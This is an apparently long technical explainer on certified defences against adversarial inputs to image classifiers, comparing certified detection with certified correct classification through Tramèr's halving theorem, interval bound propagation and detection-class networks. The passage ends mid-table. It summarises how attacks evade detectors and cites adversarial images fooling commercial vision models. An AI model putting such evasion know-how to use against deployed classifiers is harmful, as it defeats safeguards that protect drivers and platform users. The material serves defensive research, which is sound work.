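# Certified detection versus certified correct classification of adversarial inputs

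## Two promises about an attacked input

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial input is an ordinary input that an attacker has changed so that the classifier mislabels it. Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that, for many neural networks, an attacker can find a change too small for a person to see or hear that still flips the predicted class. Such changes rarely occur by chance, but a computer can find them with little computation.

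Researchers have known about the problem for more than a decade and have not solved it. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs using only old, basic techniques and fooled commercial systems that read images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their attacks on person recognition and content filters succeeded 22% to 100% of the time across six models.

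A defender can aim for a classifier that still gives the correct label after an attacker changes the input. A weaker aim is to let the system raise an alarm instead of giving a label, and pass the input to a person or another system. In many safety-critical uses, refusing to give a label does less harm than giving a wrong one, as *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) argues. Both aims now have certificates, which are proofs about one particular input that cover every attack of a stated kind. The weaker promise should be easier to prove, but it is not obvious how much easier, or what drawbacks come with it.

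### What the attacker may do

No proof covers every possible change to a picture, since an attacker who could replace the whole picture could swap in a picture of something else. Each certificate therefore holds only for attackers under a stated limit, and most papers use one of two kinds of limit.

Norm-bounded attacks may touch every pixel but must keep the total change small. An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Write $x$ for the clean image, $\hat{x}$ for the attacked one and $\delta=\hat{x}-x$ for the difference. The usual measures of its size are

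$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance. An attack radius $\epsilon$ in either norm defines a ball around $x$, and the attacker may choose any point in it. Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1, so an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight steps. An $\ell_2$ radius limits the combined change across all values. With a radius of 0.5 on a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the attacker can move one value by half its range or all of them by a little over two steps.

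Patch attacks work the other way round: the attacker may do anything at all, but only inside one small region. This is the usual model of a sticker on a real object. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, write the set of images within the attacker's reach as

$$\mathbb{A}(x)=\{(J-P)\odot x+P\odot x'' \;:\; P\in\mathbb{P}\}.$$

Here $P$ is a grid of zeros and ones that marks the patch, $\mathbb{P}$ is the set of positions the patch may take, $J$ is a grid of ones, $x''$ is any image, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The attacked image matches the clean one outside the patch and can contain anything inside it. A common test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, uses a square patch 32 pixels wide, which covers about 2% of the picture.

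Tramèr (2022) notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a patch's size, measured as the number of contiguous changed pixels, is not a mathematical distance because it violates the triangle inequality. For example, two small patches in opposite corners of a picture do not combine into one small patch. Results that rely on distances therefore do not automatically apply to patches.

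### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

A defence can withstand every attack its designers try and still fail against a new one. A certificate is a computation on the model and one input whose result holds for every point within the attacker's reach, regardless of the attack method. Certificates are especially important for detectors, because many that performed well against a fixed set of attacks were later broken. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten published detection methods they tested by attacking both the detector and the classifier. Uncertified patch defences have the same weakness. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that attacks built with knowledge of the defence get past many existing ones.

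The simplest illustration of how one computation can cover infinitely many attacks comes from the tutorial by Brau and colleagues. Suppose a network gives each class a score, and suppose its Lipschitz constant is $L$, which means that moving the input by a distance $r$ moves the list of scores by at most $Lr$. Then a large lead for the winning class cannot vanish over a short distance. In the $\ell_2$ norm, with $F_y(x)$ the winning score, the label cannot change anywhere within

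$$\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

of $x$. If $L=1$ and the winner leads by 0.7, the safe radius is just under 0.5. One run of the network is enough to compute it, given a value of $L$ that somebody has already proved.

Failing to get a certificate doesn't prove that an input is unsafe, because the bound may be pessimistic and the true safe radius far larger. For common types of network, settling every case with either a proof or a working attack is an NP-complete problem, so practical methods fail to certify some safe inputs. Brau and colleagues also caution that the calculation above shows only that a label is stable, so a model that is confidently wrong gets a certificate that it will stay wrong. Researchers therefore use test images whose correct labels they know. The standard measure, certified accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and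 the method certifies.

Those test images are clean, and the proof covers a clean image and all its possible attacked versions. A deployed system, however, receives images that may already have been attacked. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that most patch certificates apply to the stage before deployment. Whether one can certify an input that may already carry a patch is a separate problem.

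### Scoring the two promises

Tramèr gives definitions that put both promises in the same form. Let clean inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$ come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, let $d$ be a distance, and let the symbol $\bot$ stand for an alarm. The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The ordinary risk of a model $f$ is its error rate on clean inputs:

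$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big].$$

For a classifier with no alarm, the robust risk at radius $\epsilon$ is the error rate when the attacker picks the worst point in the ball:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}\{f(\hat{x})\neq y\}\Big].$$

For a model that may raise an alarm, the robust risk with detection is

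$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\neq y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big].$$

Under the second condition in the braces, the attacker wins by getting a wrong label out with no alarm. The first condition concerns the clean input, where an alarm counts as an error because $\bot$ is not equal to $y$. Under the second condition alone, a useless detector that raises an alarm on every input would have zero risk, because no attack could get a wrong label out of it. The first condition raises its risk to 1.

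Papers on patches use different words. They call the stronger promise certified recovery: for every $x'$ in $\mathbb{A}(x)$ the system returns the correct label. For certified detection they keep the label and the alarm apart, so that a classifier $f$ always returns some label and a warning function $w$ decides separately whether to distrust it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, count a clean input as certified if

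$$\text{for every } x'\in\mathbb{A}(x):\quad f(x')\neq y \;\Longrightarrow\; w(x')=\text{True},$$

though some other papers ask for a warning whenever the label changes, which comes to the same thing when the clean label is right.

This condition does not limit false alarms, so the always-alarm detector satisfies it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such a trivial detector can certify every input. Their certified accuracy counts an input if $f$ labels it correctly and the certificate holds, whether or not the system raises an alarm on the clean image. Their main classifier labels 82.5% of clean ImageNet images correctly, so pairing it with the always-alarm detector would give a certified accuracy for detection of 82.5% too.

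The same paper offers a remedy. It sorts clean inputs into eight cases by whether the label is correct, whether there is a warning and whether there is a certificate. Silent certified accuracy is the share of clean inputs with a correct label, no warning and a certificate. The always-alarm detector scores zero. For a classifier that never raises an alarm, silent certified accuracy equals certified accuracy, so the two promises can be measured on the same scale. Every input counted in silent certified accuracy meets neither condition in the braces of Tramèr's definition, so on a given test set this accuracy cannot exceed $1-R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}$, with $\mathbb{A}(x)$ in place of the ball when the attack is a patch. Any gap between them consists of inputs on which every attack would fail but which the method cannot certify.

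### One speed-limit sign

An attacker might want a car to read a 50 km/h sign as 100 km/h, an example Zhou and colleagues also use. The sign is either clean or attacked, and the system can label it correctly, label it wrongly or raise an alarm.

| Sign | Output | Certified correct classification | Certified detection | Certified detection, silent on the clean sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 km/h | permitted | permitted | permitted |
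| Clean | 100 km/h | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Clean | Alarm | ruled out | permitted | ruled out |
| Attacked | 50 km/h | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Attacked | 100 km/h | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Attacked | Alarm | ruled out | permitted | permitted |

Once false alarms count as errors, correct classification and detection differ in only one case, an alarm on an attacked sign, which only detection counts as a success. How useful that alarm is depends on what happens next. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a safe stop for a car, a human reviewer for an image platform and a second check for a face-recognition gate. These are reasonable fallbacks, but an attacker who only wants the car to stop can still succeed by triggering the alarm, and a detection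 certificate doesn't protect against that.

The sign is only an illustration and does not show how attacks fare on real roads. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sticker attacks on stop signs and 25 mph signs against four commercial car models. The attacks were meant to hide the sign from the car rather than make the car misread it. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect, though an attack worked every time against some functions. One likely reason is that the cars keep a recognised sign in memory until they have passed it, so an attack meant to hide the sign has to succeed at every moment of the approach.

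### In what sense detection is easier

A certificate of correct classification is also a certificate of detection at the same radius. If every point in the ball around $x$ gets the correct label $y$, then every point gets either $y$ or an alarm, and the clean input $x$ gets $y$ because it is in the ball. A classifier that never outputs $\bot$ therefore has $R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f)=R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f)$. The same argument works for patches, with $\mathbb{A}(x)$ in place of the ball. So one can certify at least as large a share of inputs for detection as for correct classification, with no false alarms and no extra computation, though a particular detector may do worse than a particular classifier.

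A detector's advantage can be measured in four ways. The first is by the strength of the attacker it withstands. With the same share of inputs certified, a detector may tolerate a larger attack radius than a classifier. Tramèr proved that, ignoring computing time, detection at a given radius corresponds to classification at half that radius. Patch attacks have no radius, so the comparison uses the number of patches the defence can handle. The second way is to compare the share of inputs certified against the same attacker, which silent certified accuracy measures.

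Third, the methods differ in how much computation they need. Randomized smoothing labels many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, so it needs hundreds to thousands of runs of the network for each prediction. On ImageNet, the Lipschitz-margin detectors of Zhang and colleagues ran 9 to 20 times faster than randomized smoothing. On standard networks, however, these detectors rely on a local estimate of the Lipschitz constant, and their certificates cover only some of the attacks they catch. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the certificates covered 62% to 82% of the successful attacks.

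Finally, detection usually does worse on false alarms. An early example is from 2017. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* offers a method that is guaranteed to detect every adversarial input within its limit but may also flag some clean ones. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one of the detectors built by Zhang and colleagues flagged 93.6% of clean inputs. Training the underlying classifier on adversarial inputs reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

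## Detection at one distance and classification at half of it

Suppose two clean inputs lie on a number line, one at −1 labeled "left" and one at +1 labeled "right", and an attacker can move either by at most $\epsilon$. A classifier with no alarm can withstand any $\epsilon$ below 1 by answering "left" for negative numbers and "right" for the rest. At $\epsilon=1$ every such classifier fails, because the attacker can move either input to 0, and any label for 0 is wrong for one of them. A detector can withstand any $\epsilon$ below 2 by answering only at −1 and +1 and raising an alarm everywhere else. At $\epsilon=2$ it fails too, because the attacker can turn one clean input into the other, where an alarm would be a false alarm.

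On the line, a detector tolerates twice the distance that a classifier does. Tramèr proved that this factor of two holds for any data and any number of classes, if computing time is ignored. There is one theorem for each direction of the conversion between detectors and classifiers, and both proofs are short.

### From a detector to a classifier

Start with a detector $f_{\text{det}}$ whose error rate on clean inputs is $R(f_{\text{det}})=\alpha$ and whose robust risk with detection at distance $\epsilon$ is $\beta$. The theorem gives a classifier $f_{\text{clf}}$, with no alarm, for which

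$$R(f_{\text{clf}})\le\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^{\epsilon/2}_{\text{adv}}(f_{\text{clf}})\le\beta.$$

The classifier first runs the detector on an input $\hat{x}$, which may have been attacked. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns it. If the detector raises an alarm, the classifier searches for any input $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector does label, and returns that label. If there is no such input, it returns a random label.

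Suppose the detector is robust on a clean input $x$ with correct label $y$, meaning that it labels $x$ correctly and either outputs $y$ or raises an alarm at every point within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The attacker moves $x$ to some $\hat{x}$ at most $\epsilon/2$ away.

1. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is $y$, since $\hat{x}$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
2. If the detector raises an alarm and the search finds an accepted $x'$, the triangle inequality gives $d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$. So $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and its label can only be $y$.
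3. The search cannot come back empty, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$.

The classifier therefore returns $y$ in every case. If the detector is robust at $\epsilon$ on a clean input, the classifier is robust at $\epsilon/2$ on that input, which gives the bound $\beta$. The classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on clean inputs, because it repeats the detector's label whenever there is one.

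On the number line, suppose the detector labels points at or below −0.9 "left", labels points at or above 0.9 "right", and raises an alarm in between. It is robust at $\epsilon=1.8$, since an attacker who starts from +1 can get no further than −0.8. If the attacker moves +1 down by 0.9, to 0.1, the detector raises an alarm and the search covers everything from −0.8 to 1. The only accepted points in that range lie between 0.9 and 1, and they are all labeled "right".

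Engineers who design error-correcting codes have long used the same argument. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111 over a line that sometimes flips a digit. The two words differ in three places, so one or two flips cannot turn one into the other, and a receiver who only wants to detect errors can detect up to two. A receiver who wants to correct errors picks the nearest valid word, which works for only one flip. If two flips turn 000 into 011, the receiver wrongly picks 111. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. In Tramèr's version, clean inputs replace the valid words and the attacker's change replaces the flipped digits. The analogy is limited because engineers can choose words that lie far apart, but nobody can choose how far a photograph of a cat lies from the nearest photograph of a dog.

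### From a classifier to a detector

The other theorem starts with a classifier $f_{\text{clf}}$ whose robust risk at distance $\epsilon/2$ is $\beta$ and gives a detector with

$$R(f_{\text{det}})\le\beta \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f_{\text{det}})\le\beta.$$

The detector runs the classifier on an input $\hat{x}$ to get a label $\hat{y}$, then searches for any point within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that gets a different label. If such a point exists, the detector raises an alarm. Otherwise it returns $\hat{y}$. In effect, it raises an alarm on inputs near the classifier's decision boundary, where the label changes.

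Take a clean input $x$ on which the classifier is robust at $\epsilon/2$, so that every point within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$ gets the correct label $y$. The search around $x$ finds nothing, and the detector returns $y$ with no false alarm. Now let the attacker move $x$ to some $\hat{x}$ at a distance of at most $\epsilon$, and suppose that the detector accepts $\hat{x}$ with label $\hat{y}$. Then every point within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ gets $\hat{y}$. Consider the midpoint

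$$m=\frac{x+\hat{x}}{2}.$$

Some point lies within $\epsilon/2$ of both $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Its label is $y$ because it is that close to $x$, and $\hat{y}$ because it is that close to $\hat{x}$. A point has only one label, so $\hat{y}=y$, and the detector never accepts an attacked version of $x$ with a wrong label.

On the number line, the classifier that changes its label at 0 is robust at a distance of 0.9. The detector built from it raises an alarm on any input less than 0.9 from 0. If the attacker moves +1 by 1.8, to −0.8, the classifier labels it "left", but the search finds points just above 0 labeled "right", so the detector raises an alarm.

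Tramèr states both theorems for an arbitrary metric, meaning any distance that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. The detector-to-classifier proof uses only these properties, but the proof in the other direction also needs a midpoint, which does not exist under some metrics. Suppose that distance is the number of changed pixels and that the attacker may change one. No two images differ by half a pixel, so any classifier that labels clean images correctly is automatically robust at distance 1/2. The detector built from it finds nothing when it searches around an input and never raises an alarm, so a one-pixel change that fools the classifier may also fool the detector. If the attacker may change two pixels, the theorem holds again, because undoing one of the two changes gives a midpoint.

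The missing premise holds in the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms, where the average of two images is always available. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explicitly states a similar condition for a related theorem, requiring that the attacker's full range of changes be reachable in several smaller steps of equal range. Patches need separate arguments because their size is not a distance.

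The two constructions also differ in clean accuracy. A classifier built from a detector keeps the detector's clean accuracy, but a detector built from a classifier has only the classifier's robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$, because it rejects clean inputs on which the classifier isn't robust. If a classifier is right on 90% of clean inputs and robustly right on 60%, the detector answers correctly on 60% and raises false alarms on the 30% where the classifier is right but not robust. The guarantee at the doubled distance therefore applies only to the 60%.

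### Computing time and training data

Neither search is practical for a neural network in general. Looking for an accepted input near $\hat{x}$ is a non-convex optimisation problem, in which a method that only moves downhill can get stuck far from the best answer. Checking that no nearby point has a different label is the same NP-complete problem that makes exact certificates impractical.

Both constructions, however, leave the original model unchanged and alter only what happens after an input arrives, and they need no extra training data. Tramèr argues that this makes the result more informative than it might seem, because the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. Earlier researchers had proved that, for an artificial task, greater robustness requires more data regardless of computing power. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on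 attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training, can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still do far worse on new ones.

Some limits on classifiers imply limits on detectors. Suppose that, for some task, every classifier with clean error of at most $\alpha$ has robust risk of at least $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$. Then every detector with clean error of at most $\alpha$ has robust risk with detection of at least $\beta$ at distance $2\epsilon$, because a detector with lower risk would yield a classifier that violates the first bound. Tramèr's paper has $\epsilon/2$ here instead of $2\epsilon$, which appears to be a slip, because a detector robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields only a classifier robust at $\epsilon/4$.

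Hardness results about computing time do not carry over from classification to detection. For some artificial tasks, cryptographic assumptions imply that learning a robust classifier is computationally infeasible. A fast robust detector for such a task would yield only a slow classifier, which is consistent with those results. So the theorems leave open whether detection has an advantage much larger than a factor of two when both systems must be fast.

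*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) later considered a different setting, in which the attacker may submit any input and both sides have limited computing power. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that defending by detection and defending by giving correct answers are equivalent for classification. Detection is usually expected to be easier, but for tasks that generate an output, such as text, they construct a case where a defender can give correct answers but provably cannot detect attacks, under several cryptographic assumptions.

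A rewritten version of the paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), explains why classification is special in its proof. If two models give different labels to one input, at least one of them is wrong, whereas two different generated answers may both be right. Tramèr's midpoint argument depends on the same fact. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss also note that Tramèr's reduction does not apply in their setting, so neither result settles how detectors and classifiers compare in speed under a distance limit.

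### Raising an alarm whenever the certifier fails

A certifier makes the classifier-to-detector construction practical. It tries to prove that the label is constant within $\epsilon/2$ of the input, which avoids searching every nearby point. The system returns the label if the proof succeeds and raises an alarm if it fails. Tramèr points out that this idea is already implicit in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, whose method flags inputs it cannot certify.

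Since certifiers miss some safe inputs, this detector may raise more false alarms than one with an exact search. The midpoint proof still works because it uses only the certifier's successful proofs. If the certifier succeeds at $\epsilon/2$ around both the clean input and the attacked one, the classifier gives both the same label as their midpoint. Every test image that counts towards certified accuracy for correct classification at $\epsilon/2$ therefore also counts towards silent certified accuracy for detection at $\epsilon$. The classifier needs no retraining, and the extra computation is one certifier run per input.

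Suppose the system checks each input at radius $r$ instead of $\epsilon/2$. A clean input then needs a certificate at $r$ to avoid a false alarm. Its label must also be constant within $\epsilon-r$, so that its safe ball meets the safe ball around any accepted attack within $\epsilon$ and the attack can't have a wrong label. Setting $r=\epsilon/2$ makes the larger of $r$ and $\epsilon-r$ as small as possible. With $r=\epsilon$, every correctly labelled clean input gets a detection certificate, because it lies inside the ball that the certifier checks around the attacked input. But the detector then stays silent only on clean inputs that have a certificate at the full radius, so its silent certified accuracy is no better than certified accuracy for correct classification.

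Speed depends on the certifier. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built one into the network itself. Let $y_i$ be the score of class $i$, let $j$ be the winning class, and let $K_i$ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the score of class $i$. Their network adds an alarm output with the score

$$y_\bot=\max_{i\ne j}\{y_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\epsilon\}.$$

This is the highest score that a rival class could reach within distance $\epsilon$ if its score rose as fast as possible while the winning class's score fell as fast as possible. The network raises an alarm unless the winning score is higher. Since the bounds $K_i$ can be computed before any input arrives, the check adds almost no computation.

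Leino and colleagues prove that a network that checks at $\epsilon/2$ never gives different labels to two points within $\epsilon$ of each other, although either point may trigger an alarm. The proof applies the same midpoint argument to every pair of inputs instead of to clean inputs and their attacked versions. On the MNIST handwritten digits, they reached 63% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58. By Tramèr's theorem, the same check gives certified detection for 63% of the test digits at a radius of 3.16.

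All this assumes that the certifier's proofs are sound. An unsound certifier lets attacks pass a detector of this kind unnoticed, while an overcautious one causes false alarms. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that attackers could exploit earlier implementations that sometimes certified inputs they should not have. One weak point is power iteration, an approximate method for computing bounds such as the $K_i$ above, which Leino and colleagues also use. Its result may be too small to be a true bound. Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a new certifier and proved its code correct in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs.

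### Alarms on barely changed inputs

Tramèr's definition counts an alarm on a clean input as an error, but not an alarm on the same input after the smallest possible change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that such alarms cause problems in real systems. If a car's classifier rejects a slightly smudged speed sign, a human may need to step in.

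Their example is a detector called CCAT, which they tested on MNIST at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.4. It raised alarms on only 1.82% of clean digits, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.50%. Yet for 99.30% of the test digits, they could trigger an alarm with a change no larger than 0.02, a twentieth of the radius. A system with a low false-alarm rate can therefore still be very easy for an attacker to shut down.

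Chen and colleagues count an alarm as an error whenever the change is at most $a\epsilon$, where $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. At $a=0$ this is Tramèr's measure, and at $a=1$ every alarm within the radius is an error, as in ordinary classification. For two classes, they take a classifier and raise an alarm on any input within $\delta\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. The risk of this detector is at most the classifier's robust risk at distance

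$$\epsilon'=\max\{(a+\delta)\epsilon,\;(1-\delta)\epsilon\}.$$

With $a=0$ and $\delta=1/2$, this gives Tramèr's factor of two. For other values of $a$, the best choice is $\delta=(1-a)/2$, which gives $\epsilon'=(1+a)\epsilon/2$. So if the system must correctly label everything up to half the radius ($a=1/2$) and may raise alarms only beyond that, its task is as hard as classification at three quarters of the radius.

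The number line shows the same tradeoff. If the system raises an alarm on anything within 0.9 of the boundary at 0, an attacker must move a clean input by about 1.9 to get a wrong label, but a move of just over 0.1 sets off the alarm. With a margin of 0.5, the distances are 1.5 and 0.5. They always add up to 2, so increasing the detection distance reduces the distance over which the system still gives the correct label.

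Chen and colleagues also built a fast version for CIFAR-10, which uses a standard ten-step attack to look for a nearby point with a different label. They set the search radius so that about 5% of correctly labelled clean images caused an alarm. This gave a radius of 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, whereas the theorem calls for 4/255 against attacks of 8/255. Robust accuracy with detection, which they measured with attacks and did not prove, was 57.1% against their strongest combination of attacks at 8/255, compared with 50.0% for the best earlier method they tested. It stayed at 57.1% when alarms on changes of up to a tenth of the radius also counted as errors.

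Palumbo and colleagues combined alarms with transduction, in which the system receives the batch of possibly attacked test inputs before choosing a model. For two classes, their theorem requires only that a classifier exist that is perfectly robust at $2\epsilon/3$, compared with $2\epsilon$ for the corresponding guarantee with transduction alone. They check each input at $\epsilon/3$ rather than $\epsilon/2$ because their training guarantee makes the classifier robust around one particular point between the clean and attacked inputs, while the doubling argument would need it to be correct throughout a ball around the clean input. Their procedure may also fail to find a suitable model, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

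### Certified systems on CIFAR-10

Tramèr compared the theorems with two certified systems for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10. One is a classifier from Zhang and others (2020). The other is a detector from Sheikholeslami and others (2021), a network with an extra output class for attacked inputs. The percentages are the shares of test images with a certificate, and a false alarm counts against the detector.

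| Attack radius | Certified detection | Certified correct classification |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | not in the comparison | 39% |
| 8/255 | 37% | 33% |
| 16/255 | 32% | not in the comparison |

The theorems link detection at 8/255 with classification at 4/255, where the figures are 37% and 39%. They also link detection at 16/255 with classification at 8/255, where the figures are 32% and 33%. Tramèr takes the close match as support for the view that, with current techniques, detection works at about twice the distance that classification does. The results are consistent with that general rule, but two pairs of numbers from two separately trained systems are thin evidence for it.

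At a radius of 8/255, the detector certifies 37% of images and the classifier 33%. The gain from doubling the attack radius is only four percentage points here because the classifier's certified accuracy falls slowly as the radius grows, from 39% at 4/255 to 33% at 8/255. On a task where it fell steeply, the same doubling would add many more certified images.

The detector's 37% at 8/255 is also slightly below the 39% that the theorem promises from the classifier. Tramèr describes the promised detector as inefficient and counts efficiency as an advantage of the 37% one. But if the classifier's certifier is fast enough to run on every input, raising an alarm whenever it fails to certify an input at 4/255 gives 39% at 8/255 with no new training. In that case, coverage is not a reason to build the separate detector.

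Tramèr warns that the reduction is less meaningful for certified defences than for defences tested only against attacks. Given unlimited time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by trying every image within the attack radius, which for a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 4/255 means up to $9^{3072}$ images. So a slow classifier with much higher certified accuracy than today's best would not be very surprising, and a certified detector that implied such a classifier would not be suspicious.

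The theorem can test whether claims about defences without certificates are plausible. Tramèr surveyed 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy with detection of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a radius of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%.

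Palumbo and colleagues later applied the test to their own system, which reached 73.9% against their strongest attack at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. They compared this with 79%, the robust accuracy of the best classifier that Tramèr had found at 4/255. They call that figure a theoretical upper bound, but a better classifier would raise it. The same paper shows how much results without proofs can vary. In the main experiment, adding alarms to a network with ordinary adversarial training raised its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 44.8% to 63.4%, but in a separate comparison of attacks, an adversarially trained model with alarms fell to 45.8%.

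## Networks with an added detection class

A network can also learn when to raise an alarm. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) gave a classifier one extra output, the detection class. On CIFAR-10 the network has eleven outputs instead of ten, and it raises an alarm whenever the eleventh has the highest score. Laidlaw and Feizi had earlier trained such a class against attacks, but Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained theirs using proven bounds so that they could certify detection for many images.

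In use, this detector needs no more computation than an ordinary classifier, because raising an alarm takes only one run of the network. The proofs are computed beforehand, on test images.

### Interval bound propagation

The proofs rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), which follows a range of possible values through the network instead of a single image. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues showed in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019) that this simple technique could be used to train large networks with certificates.

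1. Give each input value a range. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\epsilon$, a value $x_i$ can lie anywhere from $x_i-\epsilon$ to $x_i+\epsilon$.
2. Pass the ranges through a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$. If the ranges have midpoints $m$ and half-widths $r$, the new midpoints are $Wm+b$ and the new half-widths are $|W|r$, where $|W|$ is $W$ with all minus signs removed. The signs don't matter for the width, because the attacker can push each input whichever way raises the output.
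3. Pass the ranges through the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A larger input never gives a smaller output, so it is enough to apply the function to both ends of each range.
4. Repeat for every layer.

In symbols, one layer turns the bounds into

$$\underline{h}=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wm+b-|W|r),\qquad \overline{h}=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wm+b+|W|r).$$

The calculation takes about as long as two ordinary runs of the network. It produces a box, which is a separate range for each value at that layer, and the box contains everything an attack could produce there.

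The box usually contains much more than that. For example, a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the absolute value of $x$, has outputs between 0 and 1 when $x$ is between −1 and 1. IBP gives each term a range from 0 to 1 and adds these to get a range from 0 to 2, because it doesn't account for one term always being zero. Such errors grow with the depth of the network.

The final ranges are typically too wide to prove anything on a network with ordinary training. IBP works when the training rewards narrow ranges. Training with tighter bounding methods has generally given worse results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation from earlier work that tighter bounds make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimise.

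A certifier can do better at the last layer by bounding the differences between scores instead of the scores themselves. Suppose one class scores $h+1$ and another scores $h$, with $h$ between 0 and 5. Their separate ranges, 1 to 6 and 0 to 5, overlap, so they don't establish which class scores higher, but the difference between the two scores is always 1.

### Either the true class or the alarm

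Write $s_k$ for the score of class $k$, $y$ for the correct class, and $s_\bot$ for the score of the detection class. To certify correct classification, the true class must beat each wrong class everywhere in the ball around $x$. Leaving ties aside, this means that for every $k\neq y$,

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big(s_y(x')-s_k(x')\big)\ge 0.$$

For certified detection, it is enough that one of the two permitted outputs beats $k$ at each point:

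$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\max\big\{s_y(x')-s_k(x'),\;s_\bot(x')-s_k(x')\big\}\ge 0.$$

The network can assign different classes to different points in the ball, for example the true class near the clean image and the detection class further out.

This freedom makes the condition harder to check. If a certifier bounds the two margins separately, it can only find out whether one particular output beats $k$ everywhere. The solution is to mix them. The larger of two numbers is never smaller than a weighted average of them, so for any weight $\eta$ between 0 and 1,

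$$\max\{s_y-s_k,\;s_\bot-s_k\}\;\ge\;(1-\eta)s_y+\eta s_\bot-s_k.$$

The right-hand side acts like the margin of a single blended class over $k$. It is linear in the last hidden layer's values, which IBP has already bounded with a box. Its minimum over this box occurs where each value with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its range and each value with a negative coefficient is at the upper end. If this minimum is at least zero for some $\eta$, no attack in the ball can make class $k$ win. The certifier repeats this for every wrong class and may use a different $\eta$ each time.

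For example, let $z$ be a hidden value between −1 and 1. Suppose the true class beats $k$ by $z+0.5$ and the detection class beats $k$ by $-z+0.5$.

| $z$ | Margin of the true class | Margin of the detection class | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
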